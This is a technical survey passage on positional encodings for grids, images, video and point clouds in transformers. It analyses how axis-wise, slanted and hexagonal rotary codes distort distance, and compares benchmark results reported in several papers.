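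Li and colleagues trained a separate small transformer for each of 400 ARC tasks, using a million generated examples per task and one token per cell. This tests whether a model can learn a known rule, whereas ARC requires inferring a new one. A standard Vision Transformer with a learned table solved 18% of test grids. A version called ViTARC-VT solved 66%, and the final model, ViTARC, solved 75%.

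The rise from 18% to 66% can't be attributed to the encoding alone, because ViTARC-VT combined three changes. It used a fixed 2D sinusoid, with half of each code for the column and half for the row. It also added tokens that marked the ends of rows and the edges of the grid, and it padded every grid to the same height and width before numbering the cells. The standard model had added its padding at the end of the sequence, so the same number referred to different rows and columns in grids of different widths, and no fixed table can learn a consistent layout from such numbers.

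A comparison on ten tasks comes closer to isolating the effect of the encoding. With the common layout in place, models with a learned table solved 40% of test grids on average, while those with the 2D sinusoid solved 72%, or 73% with learned weights for position and content. Each position number now always referred to the same cell, so a model could in principle have learned the grid's arrangement through the table, but it did not learn it well enough in the training available. More training might have closed the gap. On the same ten tasks, the full ViTARC model solved under 1% of grids after training on 500,000 examples and 73% after a million. Because accuracy can rise this suddenly, a low score may only mean that an encoding needs more training.

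ViTARC also uses a 2D version of ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the Manhattan distance between the two cells. On 100 tasks, removing this penalty cut the average score from 78.8% to 60.8%, the largest drop from removing any one of the final model's additions. But the penalty is probably less useful than this drop implies, because ViTARC also encodes which object a cell belongs to. That encoding leaves fewer dimensions for the row and column, and Li and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes up for this loss. Without the object encoding, the penalty and the learned weights together raised the average from 67.3% to 75.4%.

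In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) applied a single model to the first version of ARC, training it further on the examples in each new puzzle. They placed the grids at random sizes and positions on a 64 by 64 canvas and used half of the position code for the horizontal coordinate and half for the vertical. An 18-million-parameter model solved 54.5% of the puzzles, and a combination of models solved 60.4%, about the reported human average. Hu and colleagues call explicit 2D positions essential, though the score also depends on the canvas and the extra training. *Slots, Transitions, Loops* (2026) describes an ARC model that uses both 2D sinusoids and 2D rotary encoding. The model joins each cell's colour and position codes end to end instead of adding them, so the two start in separate dimensions.

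## Encoding each axis separately

The usual way to extend a one-dimensional positional encoding to a grid is to give each coordinate its own block of features, as the ARC models with two-dimensional positions do. One block encodes the column and the other the row, using sinusoidal or rotary codes. Unlike raster order, this method can represent a step down and a step across as the same distance. It still misrepresents distances in other directions, and no choice of frequencies completely removes the error.

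### One block per coordinate

Let s(x) be the sinusoidal code for the number x. The axis-wise code for the cell in column x and row y is s(x) followed by s(y). If the whole code has 512 numbers, each coordinate gets 256 of them, or 128 sine-cosine pairs. Volumes and videos need a third block, for depth or time respectively.

The dot product of two such codes is the dot product of their column blocks plus that of their row blocks. Each block is an ordinary line code, so the similarity kernel is

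K(Δx, Δy) = F(Δx) + G(Δy),  with F(u) = Σ cos(ω_i u)

where G has the same form as F but may use other frequencies. Squared distances add up in the same way:

D²(Δx, Δy) = f(Δx) + g(Δy),  with f(u) = 2 Σ (1 − cos ω_i u)

If both axes use the same frequencies, f and g are equal. With the 2017 frequencies and 512 dimensions, one step along either axis then gives a code distance of 2.7, whereas with raster order a step down gave a much larger distance than a step across. In *Learnable Fourier Features for Multi-Dimensional Spatial Positional Encoding* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2021), axis-wise sinusoids clearly outperformed sinusoids based on raster numbers in a model trained to generate images of 64 by 64 pixels.

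Axis-wise rotary encoding rotates some of the coordinate pairs in each query and key by angles proportional to x, and the rest by angles proportional to y. *2D Rotary Position Embedding for Scene Text Recognition with Transformers* proves that the attention score is the sum of a term that depends on the row offset and one that depends on the column offset. This follows because the two sets of pairs share no coordinates and each behaves like one-dimensional rotary encoding.

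The blocks can differ in size. That paper gives the row three quarters of the features, so moving five cells down and moving five cells across produce different distances in the code. The split had little effect on accuracy, which was 86.9% with three quarters for the row, 86.8% with equal halves and 86.4% with three quarters for the column.

Images also need different frequencies. A square image with N patches has only √N along each side, so Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, lower the base that sets the frequencies from 10,000 to its square root, 100. In a 64-dimensional head, each axis then has 16 frequencies, from 1 down to about 0.013 radians per patch.

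Using separate blocks for x and y prevents all cells with the same x + y from getting the same code. *A Circular Argument* (van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues, 2025) points out that this would happen in a simpler design that rotated every pair by both coordinates at the same frequency ω, because the total angle would be ω(x + y).

### Why only a quadratic gives Euclidean distance

Suppose the code distance depended only on the Euclidean distance between two positions. Then there would be some function h with

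f(a) + g(b) = h(√(a² + b²))

for all offsets a and b of zero or more. Two identical codes are at distance zero, so f(0) = g(0) = 0. Setting b = 0 gives f(a) = h(a), and setting a = 0 gives g(b) = h(b). All three functions are therefore the same, and

f(a) + f(b) = f(√(a² + b²))

Now write φ(s) for f(√s), and let s = a² and t = b². The condition becomes

φ(s) + φ(t) = φ(s + t)

Applying this repeatedly gives φ(ns) = nφ(s) for every whole number n. It follows that φ(1/n) = φ(1)/n, and then that φ(m/n) = (m/n)φ(1) for every fraction m/n. There are fractions as close as we like to any number, so if φ is continuous, φ(s) = cs for all s, where c = φ(1). Therefore

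f(a) = ca²

The quadratic f(u) = cu² works because ca² + cb² is c times the squared Euclidean distance. The same proof with |Δx| + |Δy| shows that if the code distance depends only on Manhattan distance, f must be proportional to |u|.

A sum of sines and cosines cannot be quadratic over long distances, because each frequency contributes at most 4 to f. It is not exactly quadratic over short distances either, because the fourth derivative of f at zero is −2 Σ ω_i⁴, whereas a quadratic's is zero. The proof therefore also works if the offsets have an upper limit.

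The theorem assumes that offsets can take any value, as they can in a point cloud. On a grid they are whole numbers, which allows a few exceptions. A single frequency of π, 2π/3 or π/2 radians per cell gives any two offsets of equal Euclidean length the same code distance. But these codes repeat every two, three or four cells, so they are useless for measuring distance.

### The first error term

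For small offsets, the series for the cosine gives

2(1 − cos ωu) = ω²u² − ω⁴u⁴/12 + ...

Adding up the frequencies on both axes, with the same frequencies on each, gives

D² = A(Δx² + Δy²) − B(Δx⁴ + Δy⁴) + ...

where A = Σ ω_i² and B = Σ ω_i⁴/12. The first term is exactly what Euclidean distance requires. The second depends on direction. At distance r, the sum Δx⁴ + Δy⁴ equals r⁴ along an axis but only r⁴/2 at 45 degrees, so the error shortens distances along the axes more than distances on the diagonal. In three dimensions, the sum ranges from r⁴ along an edge of a cube to r⁴/3 along its body diagonal.

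*nD-RoPE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation using frequency vectors, which give the direction and rate at which each sine-cosine pair varies across space. Equal-length vectors along the axes satisfy a "second-order balance" condition, which corresponds to the first term being the same in every direction. But the encoding is still not isotropic, because each pair depends on only one coordinate.

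### Equal distances with unequal codes

The offsets (5, 0) and (3, 4) are both five cells long. With one frequency of 0.5 radians per cell on each axis, their squared code distances are

2(1 − cos 2.5) = 3.60
2(1 − cos 1.5) + 2(1 − cos 2) = 1.86 + 2.83 = 4.69

The offsets (5, 0) and (3, 4) have the same length, but if each axis is encoded with a sine and cosine of frequency 0.5, their squared code distances are 3.60 and 4.69. The second is 30% larger, and it exceeds 4, the most that an offset along a single axis can produce with one frequency. With a frequency of 0.1, the values are 0.245 and 0.247, only 1% apart, but positions one step apart then have a squared code distance of just 0.01.

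In a volume, the gap is wider. The table uses the same frequency of 0.5 on three axes, and all three offsets have length 5:

| Offset | Direction | Squared code distance | Code distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | along an edge | 3.60 | 1.90 |
| (3, 4, 0) | within a face | 4.69 | 2.17 |
| (2.89, 2.89, 2.89) | along the body diagonal | 5.24 | 2.29 |

The encoding of each axis compresses large offsets. Splitting a distance over several axes makes each part smaller, so the encoding compresses each part less and the total is larger than for the same distance along one axis.

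Adding more frequencies does not fix this. With the 2017 frequencies and 512 dimensions, an axis-wise code gives:

| Offset | Euclidean distance | Code distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.7 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 8.2 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 10.3 |
| (13, 0) | 13 | 9.3 |

On a 14 by 14 grid, the cell at offset (3, 4) is farther away in code than a cell at the opposite end of the same row. A cell in the same row would have to be almost 23 columns away to match it. A code based on Manhattan distance would place it as far away as a cell seven columns along the row. The frequencies that Heo and colleagues chose for images also place (3, 4) farther away than (5, 0), with squared code distances of 29.0 and 17.0, although both offsets have a straight-line distance of five cells.

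### Cross-shaped similarity and diagonal lines

A plot of the similarity between one cell's code and all the others is shaped like a cross. Cells in the same row have identical row blocks, which contribute 128 of the maximum similarity of 256 no matter how many columns apart the cells are. Cells in the same column have identical column blocks, which contribute the same amount. A cell in a different row and column has no identical block, so its similarity falls in both blocks. Li, Si and colleagues plotted this pattern for joined sinusoids and found that similarity decays much faster away from the axes, whereas similarity that tracked Euclidean distance would decay at the same rate in all directions.

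The sum also limits which places an attention head can favour. With fixed query and key contents, an axis-wise rotary score has the form

S(Δx, Δy) = A(Δx) + B(Δy)

where the contents determine A and B. Suppose a head should attend along a diagonal, so that offsets (0, 0) and (3, 3) score high while (3, 0) and (0, 3) score low. Writing out the sums gives

S(0, 0) + S(3, 3) = S(3, 0) + S(0, 3)

because both sides equal A(0) + A(3) + B(0) + B(3). The two cells on the diagonal therefore can't both score higher than the two cells off it. Softmax turns sums of scores into products of weights, so each attention weight is a column factor times a row factor. If both factors are high at 0 and 3, the head attends to all four corners of a square. Van de Geijn and colleagues show such grid-like patterns for randomly chosen queries and keys.

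A head can still favour a single diagonal neighbour, but not a whole diagonal line of cells. Heo and colleagues note that the learned query and key matrices can shift the phase of each pair. A can therefore peak one column to the right and B one row down, so that their product peaks at the cell diagonally below.

Heo and colleagues suggest that sinusoidal codes added to the tokens avoid this limit, because the learned matrices can combine one token's column with another's row. The matrices do let a query's column influence which rows it attends to. But in the first layer, with the query and the contents fixed, the score is a linear function of the key's code, so it is still a column term plus a row term. The same identity therefore holds for any four keys at the corners of a rectangle.

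These limits apply to one head with fixed contents. If the contents vary, a head can follow a diagonal edge by matching patches that contain parts of it. Two layers can also move information diagonally, with the first moving it one column to the right and the second moving it one row down. Once tokens contain both coordinates, a feed-forward network can compute a function of x + y or x − y for later heads to use.

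### What learned weights can change

The distances calculated so far treat all frequencies equally, but a trained head need not do so. For fixed contents, rotary encoding gives

A(u) = Σ (a_i cos ω_i u + b_i sin ω_i u)

and the contents and learned matrices set the coefficients. Some can be negative, which allows the errors of different frequencies to cancel. For example, suppose both axes use

A(u) = 16 cos(0.25u) − cos(0.5u)

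The u⁴ terms cancel, because 16 × 0.25⁴ = 0.5⁴. The score is lower than at zero offset by 9.15 at (5, 0) and by 9.30 at (3, 4), a difference of 1.6%. With the 0.25 frequency alone, the difference would be 6.3%.

On a finite grid, the match can be exact. A symmetric function of the offsets from −13 to 13 is determined by 14 values, and 14 cosines with different frequencies between 0 and π can reproduce any such values. A 64-dimensional head has 16 frequencies per axis, which is enough to make A quadratic on a 14 by 14 grid. However, the required coefficients could be very large, and training may not find them.

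If the score falls in proportion to Δx² + Δy², softmax produces a round, bell-shaped pattern of attention. This is a useful way to attend to a neighbourhood, but it is also the only decreasing pattern that depends on distance alone, because the quadratic theorem applies to the scores as well. A head with fixed contents cannot favour a ring of patches five cells away, for instance, since

S(5, 0) + S(0, 5) = S(0, 0) + S(5, 5)

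and any gain on the ring requires an equal gain at the centre and the corner combined. The network as a whole can get around this in the same ways as for diagonals. So the theorem rules out an axis-wise code whose distances are right by default, but a model that uses such a code can still learn to represent Euclidean distance over a limited range.

In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) removed the row rotations from four trained models with rotary encoding. A probe could then predict a patch's row no better than chance, while its accuracy for the column stayed within 7 percentage points of normal. Removing the column rotations had the reverse effect. Some attention heads also specialised in one axis.

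Four other models used learned position tables, which don't impose a division into rows and columns, yet a similar division appeared. In one of these models, 20 of 3,840 internal features carried most of the position signal, and nearly all of them responded to a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns. In all four, removing the row features left the column almost fully readable. Training alone can therefore produce separate axes. The experiments examined where position is stored, so they don't establish whether later layers combine the two coordinates into a distance.

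### What current models use

Most recent vision models with published designs use axis-wise rotary encoding, sometimes alongside another encoding. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter image model from Meta that uses this encoding instead of its predecessor's learned position table. Each patch has coordinates between −1 and 1, whatever the size of the image. Training multiplies the coordinates by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, which makes the model less sensitive to resolution, scale and aspect ratio.

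Vision-language models often encode position twice, first in the image encoder and then in the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an image encoder that combines two-dimensional rotary encoding with a learned table, interpolated to fit each image. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination and credits the rotary part with better handling of very high resolutions.

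In the language model, the Qwen series uses multimodal rotary encoding (MRoPE), which has separate coordinates for time, height and width. The first version gave each coordinate a consecutive block of frequencies. If height gets the frequencies 1 and 0.1, for example, and width gets 0.01 and 0.001, one step down gives a squared code distance of 0.93, but one step across gives only 0.0001. The Qwen team found that this uneven division hampered the understanding of long videos. Qwen3-VL therefore assigns frequencies to the three coordinates in turn, so that each gets both high and low ones.

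Other models divide the frequencies differently. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) assigns 24 rotary pairs to time and 20 each to height and width. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) describes the three-dimensional rotary encoding used in video generation as splitting the frequencies equally among frame, height and width, and examines it in the generator Wan2.1.

Dividing the dimensions equally among three axes requires their number to be divisible by six, because each rotation needs two numbers. *Utonia* (2026), an encoder for point clouds, applies this condition to its feature vectors, and *Scaling Self-Supervised and Cross-Modal Pretraining for Volumetric CT Transformers* (2025) does the same for models of medical scans. *Back to the Features* (2025), whose model predicts how videos continue, instead rotates 20 dimensions of each head for each axis and leaves the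 last four unrotated.

There are exceptions. *OlmoEarth v1.2* (2026), a model for Earth observation, uses slanted frequencies that combine the coordinates within one rotation.

### Why designers keep the axis-wise form

One reason to encode each axis separately is compatibility with existing language models. In the version of MRoPE that *Qwen-3D* (2026) describes, a word has the same value for time, height and width, so every pair rotates by the same angle as in one-dimensional rotary encoding. A pretrained language model can therefore process text as before. *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2026) gives the same reason for its two-axis version. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out three guidelines for such encodings, which are preserving what the language model has learned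 from text, an unambiguous layout of positions, and full use of the frequencies.

As a side effect, this compatibility gives words height and width coordinates, which they do not naturally have. Two identical patches in different parts of an image can therefore get different attention scores from the same word. Circle-RoPE, a proposed remedy, arranges the patches' coordinates in a ring so that all are equally far from each word. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, prove that equal Euclidean distances do not guarantee equal rotations, since each pair of dimensions responds to only one coordinate. For example, the offsets (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5 but produce different rotations.

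Liu and colleagues also prove that when each patch has only one set of coordinates, giving all patches the same rotation relative to a word leaves no rotation between the patches. They therefore give patches one set of coordinates for attention among themselves and another for attention with words. In their experiments, relative positions among patches helped the model locate described objects precisely. Relative positions between words and patches added little and sometimes made results worse.

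Axis-wise encoding is also easy to implement, since it repeats the one-dimensional operation for each coordinate and needs no learned parameters. For volumes, it avoids storing and interpolating a large table of position vectors. It also often improves accuracy. Van de Geijn and colleagues trained small Vision Transformers on ImageNet and measured 75.6% with axis-wise rotary encoding and 72.7% with a learned table. Even a version with one frequency per axis, which completes one rotation across the image, reached 74.9%. Slanted frequencies did better still, but axis-wise encoding provided much of the improvement over the learned table.

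The advantage over a learned table depends on training and image size, however. In the *nD-RoPE* experiments, Li and colleagues trained models on images 224 pixels wide and then tested them on larger ones without retraining:

| Image width in pixels | Learned table | Axis-wise rotary |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 80.5% | 80.9% |
| 384 | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| 640 | 70.4% | 67.9% |
| 1,024 | 51.0% | 20.6% |

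YaRN, a method that rescales the rotary frequencies for larger inputs, raised the last figure to 48.0%. The rotary formula extends to any size, but a model trained on small images may not have learned to use the codes for large offsets.

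## Encoding positions along many directions

An axis-wise code distorts distance because each of its sine-cosine pairs varies along only one axis. If some pairs vary along slanted directions instead, the code distance becomes much more even across directions, at least over short offsets. Slanted directions often improve accuracy too, but spreading them exactly evenly adds little on images of the training size.

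### When a similarity kernel is isotropic

Give each pair i a frequency vector ω_i with one component per coordinate. At position p, the pair contains the sine and cosine of ω_i · p, which in the plane is ω_ix x + ω_iy y. The pair changes fastest along its frequency vector and stays constant at right angles to it. In an axis-wise code, every frequency vector has the form (ω, 0) or (0, ω). For an offset Δ, the similarity kernel and the squared code distance are

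K(Δ) = Σ cos(ω_i · Δ),  D²(Δ) = 2 Σ (1 − cos(ω_i · Δ))

The kernel is isotropic if rotating Δ never changes K. Rotating Δ one way has the same effect as rotating all the frequency vectors the other way, so an isotropic kernel needs a set of frequency vectors that stays the same under every rotation. (A vector and its negative count as the same, because cos(−z) = cos z.) The vectors of each length must therefore cover all directions evenly, filling a circle in the plane or a sphere in space.

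No finite set of nonzero frequency vectors gives an exactly isotropic kernel. A small enough nonzero rotation moves the vectors to positions not in the original set, and this changes the kernel because sums of cosines with different frequencies are different functions. Every code with finitely many dimensions is therefore only approximately isotropic.

Even a perfectly isotropic code can be a poor measure of distance. Averaging cos(ω · Δ) over a full circle of directions gives the Bessel function J₀(ωr), where r is the length of Δ. This function falls from 1 at r = 0 to −0.40 at ωr = 3.83, then rises again. With ω = 0.5, the distance between two codes would grow until their positions were 7.7 cells apart and then shrink, equally in every direction. A useful code needs frequency vectors of several lengths as well as several directions, and both use up the same limited number of dimensions.

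### Three directions 120 degrees apart

Expanding the cosine gives

D² = Σ (ω_i · Δ)² − Σ (ω_i · Δ)⁴/12 + Σ (ω_i · Δ)⁶/360 − ...

Suppose all the frequency vectors have length ω, and Δ has length r and direction θ. For an axis-wise code, the fourth-order term is the first that depends on direction.

With three vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the squared cosines of the three angles sum to 3/2 and the fourth powers of the cosines sum to 9/8, whatever θ is. The fourth-order term remains, but it is the same in every direction. Directional error first appears in the sixth-order sum, ω⁶r⁶(30 + 3 cos 6θ)/32, which varies by about 10% on either side of its mean.

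With a frequency of 0.5 radians per cell, the squared code distances are:

| Offset | Length | Two axes | Three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 3.60 | 6.34 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 4.69 | 6.33 |
| (4.33, 2.5) | 5 | 4.49 | 6.24 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 1.43 | 8.64 |
| (8.66, 5) | 10 | 6.35 | 5.49 |

The values at offsets (5, 0) and (3, 4) now differ by 0.2%, compared with 30% for two axes. This pair slightly understates the variation, which is 1.6% across all directions at five cells. At ten cells the higher-order terms dominate, and the largest value is 57% above the smallest. The code also repeats exactly every 14.5 cells along six directions, so one frequency would not be enough for a large image.

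Adding directions raises the order at which the error first appears. With M evenly spaced axes in the plane, the first term that depends on direction has order 2M, which is 4 for two axes, 6 for three and 18 for nine.

In three dimensions, the natural counterpart of the three vectors is a set of four pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Their fourth-order sum still varies with direction, from 0.44 ω⁴r⁴ to 1.04 ω⁴r⁴, a ratio of 2.3. For three perpendicular axes the ratio is 3, so the tetrahedron is only a modest improvement. Cancelling the fourth-order error takes six directions, such as those joining opposite corners of an icosahedron.

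### What slanted frequencies add to attention

In a trained rotary head, the contents of the query and key determine each pair's weight and phase, so the score rarely follows the plain kernel. Slanted frequencies still guarantee a wider choice of patterns. An axis-wise head with fixed contents cannot favour a diagonal line of cells, because its score is a column term plus a row term. A single pair with frequency vector (1, −1) can favour the diagonal because it contributes cos(Δx − Δy), which is 1 everywhere on the diagonal and −0.99 at the offsets (3, 0) and (0, 3).

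A head that uses many directions can also attend to a ring of cells at a given distance, which an axis-wise head cannot do. For example, with three directions 120 degrees apart, a frequency of 0.766, and a weight of −1 on each pair, the score is −3 at the centre and between 0.97 and 1.45 everywhere on the circle of radius 5.

### Letting training choose the directions

*Learnable Fourier Features* was an early attempt to build straight-line distance into a transformer's position code. Li, Si and colleagues draw the frequency vectors at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/γ in each component. This distribution favours no direction, and the expected value of each cosine is

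exp(−r²/2γ²)

(The paper's formula omits the 2.) The similarity therefore falls smoothly with Euclidean distance, apart from random error. With 192 vectors, that error is typically about 0.05 at long range, on a scale where identical positions score 1. The model then passes the sines and cosines through a small feed-forward network and adds the result to the token. Training adjusts both the frequency vectors and the network.

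The main test was the image-generation task in which axis-wise sinusoids beat raster-based ones. The learnable code gave the best result and the fastest training, ahead of separate learned tables for rows and columns. A learned table based on raster numbers did no better than raster-based sinusoids.

Li, Si and colleagues also tried a fixed sinusoid that combined the two coordinates before taking sines. It did poorly, so slanted directions alone were not enough to perform well. Fixed random directions did worse than learned ones, but they performed well when followed by the feed-forward network.

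In a second task, the model described buttons and icons on a screen, each located by the four edges of its box. Encoding the four edge coordinates separately gave better results on four of six measures than encoding them as two corner points or as one four-dimensional position, though the lead over two corner points was mostly not statistically significant. Two boxes may be related by a shared left edge, so straight-line distance is not an obvious measure here. The learnable code and learned tables both scored 123.4 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human descriptions, when the boxes had coordinates seen in training. The learnable code's advantage came from boxes with unseen coordinates, where it scored 82.2 against 78.5.

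RoPE-Mixed, from Heo and colleagues, brings learned directions to rotary encoding. Pair t of a query or key at (x, y) rotates by the angle

θ_t^x x + θ_t^y y

and training sets both frequencies separately for each head and layer. Setting one of them to zero in every pair gives back axis-wise rotary encoding. The extra parameters make up about 0.01% of an 86-million-parameter Vision Transformer.

Heo and colleagues first trained the models on ImageNet, then used them to detect objects in the COCO dataset and to label every pixel in ADE20k. The scores are average precision for detection and average overlap with the correct regions for labelling:

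| Task and model | Learned table | Axis-wise rotary | RoPE-Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, ViT-B | 49.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Detection, ViT-L | 51.1 | 52.2 | 52.9 |
| Pixel labelling, ViT-B | 47.7 | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Pixel labelling, ViT-L | 50.8 | 51.8 | 51.5 |

The switch to rotary encoding itself accounts for most of the improvement over the table. Slanted directions raise results by 0.4 to 0.7 points in three rows and lower them by 0.3 in the fourth. Swin restricts attention to windows and normally adds a learned bias for each offset. In that model, RoPE-Mixed improved detection by only 0.3 to 0.5 points over the learned bias.

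Training does not spread the directions evenly. Li, Wu and colleagues plotted the learned frequency vectors from one block of RoPE-Mixed and found irregular clusters at low frequencies. Van de Geijn and colleagues found that later layers learn lower frequencies and that the vectors drift towards the axes. If an isotropic kernel were important for classifying photographs, training would probably have spread the vectors more evenly.

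### Fixing the directions with a simplex

*nD-RoPE* replaces the learned vectors with ones whose directions need no training. The directions come from the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. Each scale has one frequency vector per corner, and the vectors shrink by a constant factor from one scale to the next. Each head applies its own random rotation to the whole set.

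Li, Wu and colleagues derive two requirements. The vectors must span the space, since otherwise the code would not change along some direction, and they should be as symmetric as possible. Li, Wu and colleagues also prove that a simplex gives the same second-order term in every direction, as perpendicular axes do. The simplex's short-range advantage over an axis-wise code comes from the fourth-order term, where the triangle cancels the directional error but the tetrahedron does not.

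In the ImageNet test with training images 224 pixels wide, accuracy with and without YaRN was:

| Image width | RoPE-Mixed | nD-RoPE | RoPE-Mixed with YaRN | nD-RoPE with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 80.90% | 81.07% | 80.90% | 81.07% |
| 384 | 81.82% | 81.62% | 82.17% | 82.07% |
| 512 | 79.11% | 79.46% | 80.93% | 81.34% |
| 768 | 54.72% | 66.06% | 70.01% | 77.22% |
| 1,024 | 16.63% | 35.51% | 43.48% | 68.46% |

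At the training size, nD-RoPE scores 0.15 points higher than the next-best method, RoPE-Mixed combined with a learned table. It scores lower than RoPE-Mixed from 256 to 448 pixels and higher from 512. Without YaRN, it still scores lower than an interpolated learned table on the largest images, with 52.26% against 57.50% at 896 pixels and a wider gap at 1,024. With YaRN, it scores far higher than every other method in the comparison at those sizes, which is the strongest evidence in its favour.

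The lead at 224 pixels is too small to credit to the simplex. Li, Wu and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the scales among heads, and the reported result comes from the best one, which used ten heads of six scales each. Sixteen heads of four scales scored 80.55% and four heads of sixteen scored 80.17%, both below the 80.89% of axis-wise rotary encoding. The nD-RoPE model also had 23.4 million parameters, compared with 22.1 million for the standard model with a learned table.

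nD-RoPE was more accurate than its rivals on rotated photographs, but isotropy is not a convincing explanation. After a turn of 30 degrees, nD-RoPE was 78.5% accurate and the best rival 71.3%; at 150 degrees the figures were 59.3% and 49.0%. On upright images in the same test, it was slightly less accurate than the other rotary codes. An axis-wise kernel with equal frequencies on both axes is exactly unchanged by a quarter turn, yet the axis-wise model's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 56.9% at 90 degrees. Much of that loss must come from the learned weights and the rotated pixels inside each patch. Similarly, a triangle's kernel is unchanged by a turn of 60 degrees, but nD-RoPE's lead was smallest at that angle, at 1.8 points.

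Results on video are mixed. On Kinetics-400, a set of clips showing human actions, nD-RoPE scored 75.85% at the training size. The learned table scored 75.61% at that size and did better than nD-RoPE at every larger size unless YaRN was used. Axis-wise rotary encoding scored 73.23% at the training size. YaRN raised that to 75.03% but left nD-RoPE's score at that size unchanged, so part of the gap between the two rotary encodings may come from how the baselines were run.

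For point clouds, Li, Wu and colleagues tested two forms of attention. Ordinary dot-product attention gives each pair of tokens one weight per head, while vector attention gives a separate weight to every feature. On ModelNet40, a set of 3D object models, nD-RoPE scored 85.97 with vector attention and 85.07 with dot products, both well above the 82.58 of a learned relative encoding. (The score is again average overlap with the correct labels.) SemanticKITTI, which consists of laser scans of streets, gave a different result at the training resolution:

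| Encoding | Score on SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|
| nD-RoPE, vector attention | 71.91 |
| Learned relative encoding | 71.70 |
| Axis-wise rotary | 70.25 |
| RoPE-Mixed | 68.40 |
| nD-RoPE, dot products | 67.12 |

The dot-product version came last, and the vector version led by only 0.21 points. At the two coarsest resolutions, axis-wise rotary encoding with an added position table did better than either version. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute the success of axis-wise codes there to the strong axis-aligned structure of street scans. The dot-product version does, however, need less than a third of the computation.

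They also derive an upper limit on the base that sets the frequencies, about 207 for their model of 3D objects. A base of 100 did best at six of seven point densities, but at the training density a base of 2 did slightly better (85.80 against 85.58).

### Hexagonal axes and the grid-cell argument

Chu, He and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same three directions from neuroscience in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer*. Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire when an animal is at one of the points of a hexagonal lattice. Band cells fire along parallel stripes. A single wave produces stripes, and adding three waves with directions 120 degrees apart produces a hexagonal lattice.

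Chu and colleagues argue that band cells track an animal's position, while grid cells represent distances between places. In simulations of an animal tracking its position from its own velocity, a circuit of 225 band cells was about as accurate as a circuit of 900 grid cells. Band cells need fewer neurons because each group tracks movement along one line instead of covering the whole plane. A vision transformer is given the positions of its patches, so it only needs to represent the distances between them, and Chu and colleagues conclude that its position code should resemble that of grid cells. The analogy is a reasonable source of designs, but whether those designs help a transformer has to be tested.

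Hexagonal Spiral RoPE gives every head three directions 120 degrees apart and rotates the set by 120h/H degrees for head h, where H is the number of heads. If H is even, half the heads repeat the directions of the others, because rotating the set by 60 degrees only reverses its vectors. Spreading the rotations over 60 degrees instead of 120 would then give twice as many distinct directions without adding computation.

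To measure directional variation, Chu and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the similarity over 64 directions by its mean, then average over distances from 1 to 16 patches:

| Encoding | On the patch grid | On exact circles |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-wise rotary | 0.0465 | 0.0451 |
| Three directions, same in every head | 0.0500 | 0.0462 |
| The same, with frequencies stretched to the axis-wise range | 0.0287 | 0.0264 |
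| Hexagonal Spiral RoPE | 0.0056 | 0.0005 |

The eightfold reduction from 0.0465 to 0.0056 applies to a kernel averaged over all heads. Each head computes its own softmax, and rotating a head's directions does not make its kernel any more isotropic. On exact circles, the kernel of a single spiral-code head still varies by about 0.026, compared with 0.045 for an axis-wise head. The average has some relevance because later layers can combine heads with different orientations, but no head computes its attention from the nearly isotropic kernel.

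Dividing by the mean also makes all the figures look small. Most frequencies are so low that their pairs barely turn within 16 patches, so they add almost the same amount to the similarity in every direction and raise the mean. Stretching the frequency range helps so much because it adds even slower pairs, which raise the mean further.

Chu and colleagues then trained small Vision Transformers on five datasets. The learned table is included for comparison:

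| Dataset | Axis-wise rotary | Hexagonal Spiral | Change | Learned table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 64.77% | 65.14% | +0.37 | 56.96% |
| SOCOFing (fingerprints) | 96.16% | 96.58% | +0.42 | 88.49% |
| Tongji-Palm (palm prints) | 77.97% | 82.23% | +4.26 | 85.53% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 91.41% | 90.64% | −0.77 | 94.67% |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 74.00% | 73.50% | −0.50 | 71.20% |

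Accuracy changed by less than a point on four of the five datasets, and it fell on two of those four. The claim of consistent improvement depends on choosing the better of two versions of the code for each dataset, and one of those versions uses only two directions per head. Each figure is also the best test accuracy reached during a single training run, so differences of half a point mean little.

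The 4.26-point gain on palm prints is large enough to take seriously, but the drop in directional variation doesn't explain it. A code with three directions and no turn between heads scored 81.47%, which accounts for 3.50 points of the gain, although its measured variation is slightly worse than the axis-wise code's. Having slanted directions at all seems to matter more than spacing them evenly. The same unturned code fell to 70.62% on EuroSAT, which Chu and colleagues attribute to its repeating pattern lining up across heads.

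Adding directions also leaves fewer frequencies for each one. A head with 48 dimensions has only 24 pairs, or eight frequencies for each of three directions. SpiralRoPE, an earlier design with 16 directions, scored more than 12 points below the hexagonal code on both fingerprints and palm prints. Chu and colleagues attribute this to its having too few frequencies in each direction.

### Whether axis-wise codes measure Manhattan distance

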